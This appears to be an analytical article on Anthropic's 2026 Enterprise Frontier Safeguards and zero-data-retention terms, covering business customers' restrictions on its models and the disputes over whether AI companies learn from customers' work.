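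MindStudio, a company that sells tools for building AI agents, objects that Anthropic can still read the data. It suggests "zero data custody" as a more accurate name than zero data retention. The point about wording is fair, but Anthropic's computers have to read every prompt to answer it, with or without EFS. EFS allows software to read the same prompt again for about a month afterwards. A customer that trusts Anthropic with the first reading has limited reason to worry about the second, as long as the software passes on only what Anthropic describes.

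A more serious doubt comes from Anthropic's own documentation, where the company still reserves the right to keep flagged prompts and outputs for up to two years, even for customers with ZDR, a group that seems to include those on EFS. Yet Pogorelec reports that Anthropic keeps no copy after the transfer to the customer's storage.

Both statements could be true if Anthropic keeps text that a classifier flags at the moment of the request, before the transfer, but not text that the later monitoring flags. Then a drug company could have EFS fully switched on and Anthropic could still keep some of its most sensitive chemistry questions for two years. Any customer with that kind of work should have its contract specify which flagged text Anthropic keeps.

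Customer review also creates more work for the customer. A large bank has a security team that handles alerts around the clock, and it asked to do the reviews. A regional hospital may have only two people for this, and they would have to judge whether a pattern in a researcher's questions about a virus is innocent. Anthropic's reviewers would have seen similar patterns at many customers and might have cleared the case in minutes. The hospital can keep the default terms and leave the review to Anthropic, but then Anthropic holds the text.

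Some companies don't have this choice because they can't get EFS. Companies apply through Anthropic's *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards* form, but applying does not guarantee access. A small AI hardware company like Naveen Rao's, which refused in June to let its design files leave its control, would probably be satisfied with a copy in its own cloud account. But it has less influence with Anthropic than Goldman Sachs does and may not be among the first to get access.

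EFS relies on customers to investigate themselves, so Anthropic has to know who they are and expect them to act on a Safety Case. That is a sensible reason to check applicants, but not to exclude small companies that pass the check. Anthropic could make the rule fairer by publishing what it looks for.

Moving the logs also does little to address companies' fears about what an AI company might learn while processing their work. Reports of new restrictions continued after the September announcement.

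### How far Anthropic retreated

Anthropic presents EFS as a better way to reach its original goal. Willing described the company as backing away under pressure. Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention* called the handling of ZDR "a big unforced error", especially because OpenAI and other rivals had kept ZDR.

Much of the June rule survived. Anthropic argued at launch that it had to compare requests over time, and under EFS its systems still do. Customers still can't use Fable permanently without a stored copy. In making its argument, Anthropic had never shown that it had to hold the copy itself, so giving up custody weakened the argument very little.

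Anthropic now calls ordinary ZDR "Legacy ZDR" in its documentation and offers it for models outside the Covered list. The new name also suggests that monitoring across requests will be a lasting condition of using Anthropic's best models. If next year's Opus becomes a Covered Model, its ZDR customers will presumably have to choose between EFS and the 30-day rule.

OpenAI's August 19 announcement can't have led Anthropic to develop EFS either, because Anthropic could hardly have consulted more than 100 customers and three cloud providers in the 13 days before its own announcement. But OpenAI's offer may well have affected when Anthropic announced EFS and how generous the company was in the meantime.

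The temporary ZDR is much harder to reconcile with Anthropic's account. From September 1, eligible customers could use Fable without having their conversations stored, and so without the monitoring that Anthropic had called necessary in June. Anthropic even extended the exemption to its programme for approved cybersecurity users, where the danger of misuse is presumably greatest. The programme otherwise requires data retention, but organisations with an exemption for Fable or Mythos can use it internally with ZDR.

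Anthropic may have judged that a few months without monitoring were an acceptable risk for large, well-known companies. That is a reasonable judgement, but Anthropic could have made it in June. Doing so would have avoided most of the dispute with regulated firms, which had to give up ZDR or go without Fable until September. Constellation's criticism seems right on this point.

Anthropic also gave up review by its own staff, which had been a substantive part of the June design. Its reviewers can no longer read an EFS customer's text to check a flag, warn a victim or investigate the customer. Anthropic kept the monitoring but let the customers it trusts most hold and review their own logs. Terms for everyone else stayed close to those of June.

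## Nvidia, Palantir and Booz Allen: fear that AI companies learn from customers' work

On September 14, 2026, The Information's *Anthropic Data Fears Prompt Nvidia, Palantir and Booz Allen to Restrict Model* reported that large companies feared Anthropic or OpenAI could learn from their intellectual property. Some were demanding new guarantees, and others were using the models less. Anthropic had announced thirteen days earlier that customers would be able to keep the monitored text in their own cloud accounts, but moving the logs does little to address this fear.

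### What each company did

The Information publishes for subscribers, so the details spread mainly through other outlets. 李's *AI数据隐私担忧升温，英伟达、Palantir等限制Anthropic模型使用，微软借机争夺企业客户* is a full summary for a Chinese financial news site. Reuters' shorter *Palantir, Nvidia curb AI model use over data fears, The Information reports* (2026) notes that The Information's report cited people familiar with the matter.

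| Company | What it restricted or demanded | What it still used | Source of the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to armies and large companies | Paused offering Fable to its customers, and demanded zero data retention (ZDR) that Anthropic could not revoke | OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, under ZDR | An unnamed person familiar with the talks |
| Nvidia, the chipmaker | Kept Fable out of core work such as monitoring its supply chain | Fable for less sensitive work, such as open-source software | No named source for the restriction |
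| Booz Allen Hamilton, a consultancy and US government contractor | Barred staff from using Fable on proprietary cybersecurity software | Not reported | No named source |
| A large US utility | Dropped a test of Fable for core power infrastructure after Anthropic refused irrevocable ZDR | Anthropic's products in finance and human resources | The utility itself is unnamed |

Palantir and the utility each stopped something completely, while Nvidia and Booz Allen limited what their employees could do with Fable. Neither summary describes a company giving up all Anthropic products.

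Accounts of Palantir's talks with Anthropic conflict. Reuters reports that Palantir was pressing Anthropic for an irrevocable guarantee before it would offer the models in its software, but 钛媒体's *英伟达、Palantir等据报限制使用OpenAI和Anthropic最先进AI模型* reports that Palantir had already persuaded Anthropic to promise this for every model. According to 李, talks about all models came before the June rule, and the pause and a further demand came after it. Perhaps Anthropic gave some assurance before June and then released a model without ZDR, which would explain why Palantir wanted a promise that Anthropic could not take back.

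Palantir particularly needed a permanent promise of zero data retention (ZDR) because it resells models. If it promises its own customers ZDR and Anthropic then changes its terms, Palantir has to break its promise or withdraw the model. Anthropic had a reason to refuse, because a permanent promise covering every model would include future models whose dangers it can't yet judge. The two companies could have compromised on a guarantee that covered one named model for the length of the contract.

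Nvidia's vice president for enterprise AI, Justin Boitano, said the company thinks ZDR should be on by default. Nvidia, Palantir, Booz Allen, Anthropic and OpenAI did not immediately respond to Reuters. Anthropic and OpenAI say they don't train on business customers' data by default, although they do collect metadata, which is information about how customers use a product, not the text itself. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia, Palantir, and others restrict advanced AI model usage over privacy concerns*, Anthropic says it aggregates and anonymises this data. The article adds that it is hard to find out exactly what the metadata contains.

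Defence contractors also had a reason unrelated to data to be wary of Anthropic. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that in February the US defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, asserted that companies doing business with the military could have no commercial dealings with Anthropic, though the legal basis was unclear. Palantir was exposed to that dispute because the military used Claude inside Maven Smart System, an intelligence tool built with Palantir. But Booz Allen's reported rule covers one model and one kind of work, so concern about secrets explains it better than concern about the Pentagon.

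Two other companies have rules that may have little to do with Fable. The defence company Northrop Grumman has long run open models on air-gapped servers, which have no internet connection. The drug maker Novo Nordisk lets employees use Claude for public and generic material but forbids them to enter proprietary data.

### Learning without a leak

Encryption, restricted access and quick deletion help keep text from leaking to outsiders. They help much less if the company that is supposed to have the text learns from it. If Anthropic trained a model on a prompt on day 5, deleting the prompt on day 30 would not remove what the model had learned.

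Suppose an engineer at a chip company asks Claude to lay out part of a circuit. Claude's suggestion wastes power, and the engineer corrects it with a trick the company took ten years to develop. If that correction became training data, a later version of Claude might suggest the trick to an engineer at a rival. This could happen without any document leaking, and the chip company might never find out.

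An AI company can also learn from customers' work without training a model on it. Its product managers may notice that many customers use the model for a certain job and decide to sell a product that does it. Founders had already worried about this when Anthropic released Claude Design.

ZDR is good protection against training, because Anthropic keeps no text to train on. It does much less to stop Anthropic from using what it learns about customers to build competing products. Anthropic has to know how much each customer uses to bill them, so its managers would learn something from a sharp rise in spending by design companies even if it stored no prompts.

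### Nadella's warning in July

The best-known public statement of this fear came from Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella. In a July blog post, described in *Big Tech's top executives warn enterprises are giving away too much* (Nolan, 2026), he argued that companies using models such as OpenAI's and Anthropic's were "paying twice", first with money and again with the knowledge they had to supply to make the models useful. He was most concerned about what happens when people correct a model, writing that "every correction is distilled into institutional know-how."

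Nadella also complained of a double standard, since AI companies train freely on the open internet but restrict businesses from doing the same with their models. The proposed remedy was for businesses to keep their data in "proprietary learning environments" in the cloud and use software that lets them switch between AI providers.

Microsoft sells both, and by September it was also pitching its own AI products to OpenAI's business customers, according to 李. It had offered at least one large customer a system that would run entirely on private servers and cost millions of dollars over several years. The customer was still considering the offer. But Microsoft has invested billions in both OpenAI and Anthropic, so Nadella was criticising companies whose success benefits Microsoft. Microsoft had also kept Fable 5 from its own employees in June, which suggests that the concern was more than a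 sales pitch.

Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, had made a similar argument on CNBC earlier in July, claiming that business customers were privately "livid" with their AI vendors. Palantir followed with a nine-point manifesto on "AI sovereignty". David Sacks, the White House's former AI and crypto adviser, called Karp "exactly right" and argued that OpenAI and Anthropic had formed a duopoly. Nolan points out that Karp was also promoting Palantir's own software, which is meant to let companies use any model without exposing what makes them competitive.

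Nadella is right that corrections are valuable training material. But the warning omits the contracts, under which neither company trains on a business customer's text unless the customer agrees. Nolan's account includes no evidence that either company broke those terms. The remedy also has a gap, because a company that moves its corrections into Microsoft's cloud has to trust Microsoft's promises instead of Anthropic's, unless it runs everything on servers that Microsoft can't reach.

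### What Anthropic's promise covers

"We don't train on your data" can refer to several activities, and Anthropic's terms treat them differently.

| Use of customers' data | Default business terms | Text stored under the 30-day rule | Text stored under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training Claude | No, unless the customer opts in | No | No |
| Training safety classifiers | Unclear | Apparently yes | No |
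| Staff studying patterns of use | Yes, from aggregated metadata | Only for safety, but the metadata terms still apply | The metadata terms presumably still apply |

Anthropic's firmest promise is about training Claude. In June, it ruled out using the stored text to train "new Claude models" or for any purpose unrelated to safety. The word "new" might leave Anthropic free to improve an existing model, but the ban on non-safety uses mostly closes that gap, because making Fable 5 better at designing chips is not a safety purpose. Customers can still opt in to training, so a company should know which of its administrators can agree to it on everyone else's behalf.

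A classifier is a trained model, so a general promise not to train on customers' data could be read as covering classifiers. In its June wording, however, Anthropic described reducing classifiers' mistakes as a safety purpose, which suggests that classifiers are not covered. Training classifiers on customers' data poses little danger to trade secrets, because a classifier returns only a score.

The terms are least strict about data on how customers use the products. According to Reuters, both companies collect anonymised metadata to improve their products. Even with a limit on the use of stored text, Anthropic's managers could learn from aggregated figures that insurers have started to use Claude heavily for claims. The promise about training doesn't prevent them from then launching a product for insurers. Most software companies study their customers this way, but most can't turn what they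 learn into a rival product as quickly.

The two AI companies also appear to differ on metadata. Anthropic says it doesn't train models on metadata, according to Tom's Hardware. OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, said OpenAI uses some metadata to improve its models, including the one behind its most famous result in mathematics, according to 李.

### The Navier–Stokes dispute

Six days before The Information's report, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem by proving that the standard equations for fluid motion can break down, with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time. Two mathematicians, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, had been using OpenAI's tools to work on closely related questions.

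Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, recounts that the pair worked for almost a year with Claude and with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and had a breakthrough on August 15. Buckmaster said they had put all their drafts into Codex. Buckmaster asked OpenAI whether its model had looked at those sessions and was told that it did not look up user data, but got no answer to a second question, about training.

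OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gave sceptics another reason for concern. The company wrote that its researchers and agents had not seen the pair's work before publication, but that it could not rule out that "de-identified data derived from their usage" had helped improve its models. It thought this unlikely, but the dates alone don't exclude it, because training of the new model began on August 28, nearly two weeks after the breakthrough.

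Considerable evidence also supports OpenAI. The company gave separate groups of agents all the official versions of the problem, including those that would have required the opposite answer. The two teams also got different results on the related Euler equations, which leave out a fluid's viscosity. Buckmaster and Alpöge proved a breakdown in a fluid with an outside force acting on it, while OpenAI's agents proved one without such a force.

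A day after the announcement, OpenAI told The New York Times that it was "impossible" for Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the previous two months to have influenced the system in any way, including through training, as quoted in Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize*. This statement was stronger than OpenAI's first but also narrower, because those two months include the August breakthrough but not the earlier work. Smithsonian Magazine doesn't report how the company became so certain within a day.

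Buckmaster accused nobody and admitted not knowing whether OpenAI had used the data. *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem* (Popular AI, 2026) also finds no proof that the private work trained the model.

A rumour explains the timing better. OpenAI says it started on September 1, after hearing that somebody had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems, and then put about 10,000 agents to work on Navier–Stokes. Willison calculates that the tokens used across all the problems would have cost $15 million at the public prices for GPT-6 Astra. He asks whether knowing that an unpublished solution exists might now be enough to start such a race.

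That may be the more worrying lesson for a business. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*, asks what happens when the company that supplies researchers' tools can also compete with them and spend far more doing so. No retention policy would prevent such competition, because the AI company needs only a hint that a problem is solvable.

The dispute reveals less about business contracts than the headlines implied. Popular AI explains that OpenAI may train on data from personal ChatGPT and Codex accounts unless the user opts out, but not on data from its business products or API by default. A company whose engineers work only through its business account is therefore better protected than one whose engineers sometimes use personal accounts.

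### The CRISPR-like enzyme system

Anthropic soon faced a similar complaint. In September it announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists adapted for editing genes. In *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, published by CNN on October 8, Hunt (2026) reported that a researcher had challenged the discovery's originality.

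Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called it "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. Mestre did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic had suggested.

Anthropic said that Claude was not trained on user transcripts and that its biology team could not access them, The New York Times reported in September. If both claims are true, neither the model nor the people directing it could have gotten the idea from the Copenhagen team's conversations. But the first claim is too broad as worded, because Anthropic's consumer terms allow training on conversations when the user agrees. Anthropic may have meant only the model or the accounts involved. Whether the Copenhagen team's conversations could have been used for training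 would depend largely on the researchers' account type and settings.

Similarity by itself is weak evidence of copying. Two groups that search the same kind of DNA records for the same kind of pattern may well find the same thing, and scientists made simultaneous discoveries long before AI. A mistake or an odd choice of name carried over from the Copenhagen drafts into Anthropic's result would be much stronger evidence, but neither side has reported either.

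Hunt's article came out more than three weeks after The Information's report, so it can't have caused the September restrictions. But it gave companies that already distrusted Anthropic an example involving Anthropic itself.

### Checking a promise not to train

In both disputes, outsiders had to rely largely on the AI company's account of what went into its model. Popular AI argues that this is the central weakness, because nobody outside the company can trace where a closed model's ideas came from. Willison once asked someone at OpenAI how it stops a model from repeating one user's secret to another user. The person said the company takes great pains to prevent this but would not describe how.

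An independent audit could come closest to showing whether an AI company trains its models on customers' work. The auditor would trace the text in a model's training set to its sources and check that none came from business customers who had not agreed. The auditor could do this without revealing the data to customers, but would have to repeat the work for each new model. AI companies already pay auditors to examine their security controls, though these audits usually test whether a company follows its own procedures, not what data its models learned from. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have published an audit of its training data that would settle the question.

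In June, Anthropic offered eligible organisations access logs, which can show a customer that an Anthropic employee opened its text. The logs are less useful for detecting training, because the monitoring software has a legitimate reason to read everything. A log entry for a safety check would look much like one for a program that also copied the text elsewhere. With EFS, the customer's own cloud account can record each time the software reads a file. That is better than relying on Anthropic's own log, but it still doesn't show what happened to the text afterwards.

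Customers can run a limited test by planting distinctive false details in their prompts, such as an invented name for a manufacturing process, and checking whether later models reproduce them. A match would be strong evidence that the text had reached the training data, but the lack of one would show little, because models often fail to memorise text that appears only once in their training data.

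Technical isolation is the most convincing protection, because it prevents the AI company from getting the text. It is also available on Bedrock, where Amazon again says it does not share the text with Anthropic, but the customer then has to trust Amazon, which also develops AI models. Northrop Grumman's air-gapped servers go further, since a model without an internet connection can't send anything back to its maker. Most companies can get this isolation only with open-weight models, because Anthropic does not let customers download Claude.

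Some companies were already switching to open models. These accounted for 29% of the traffic through the AI gateway run by Vercel, a web-hosting company, according to Nolan. Amazon's chief technology officer, Werner Vogels, told Nolan that customers were switching partly to cut costs and partly to see more of how the technology worked.

### Why EFS did not end the suspicion

EFS had only been announced when The Information published its report. The temporary ZDR did not automatically help Palantir, which wanted to put Fable into software it sells.

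Anthropic also kept the right to withdraw EFS, as 李 notes, and customers remembered what had happened to their ZDR agreements in June. A utility planning to connect Fable to a power grid over many years gained little from an arrangement that might end next spring.

If Anthropic later dropped its promise not to train on customer data, less text would be at risk than some customers feared, because it would hold only the last 30 days of prompts and anything it had exempted from deletion. An EFS customer could withdraw its encryption key before the new terms began. But a company that had built its products around Fable would then have to replace the model, so the more it relied on Fable, the harder it would be to refuse new terms.
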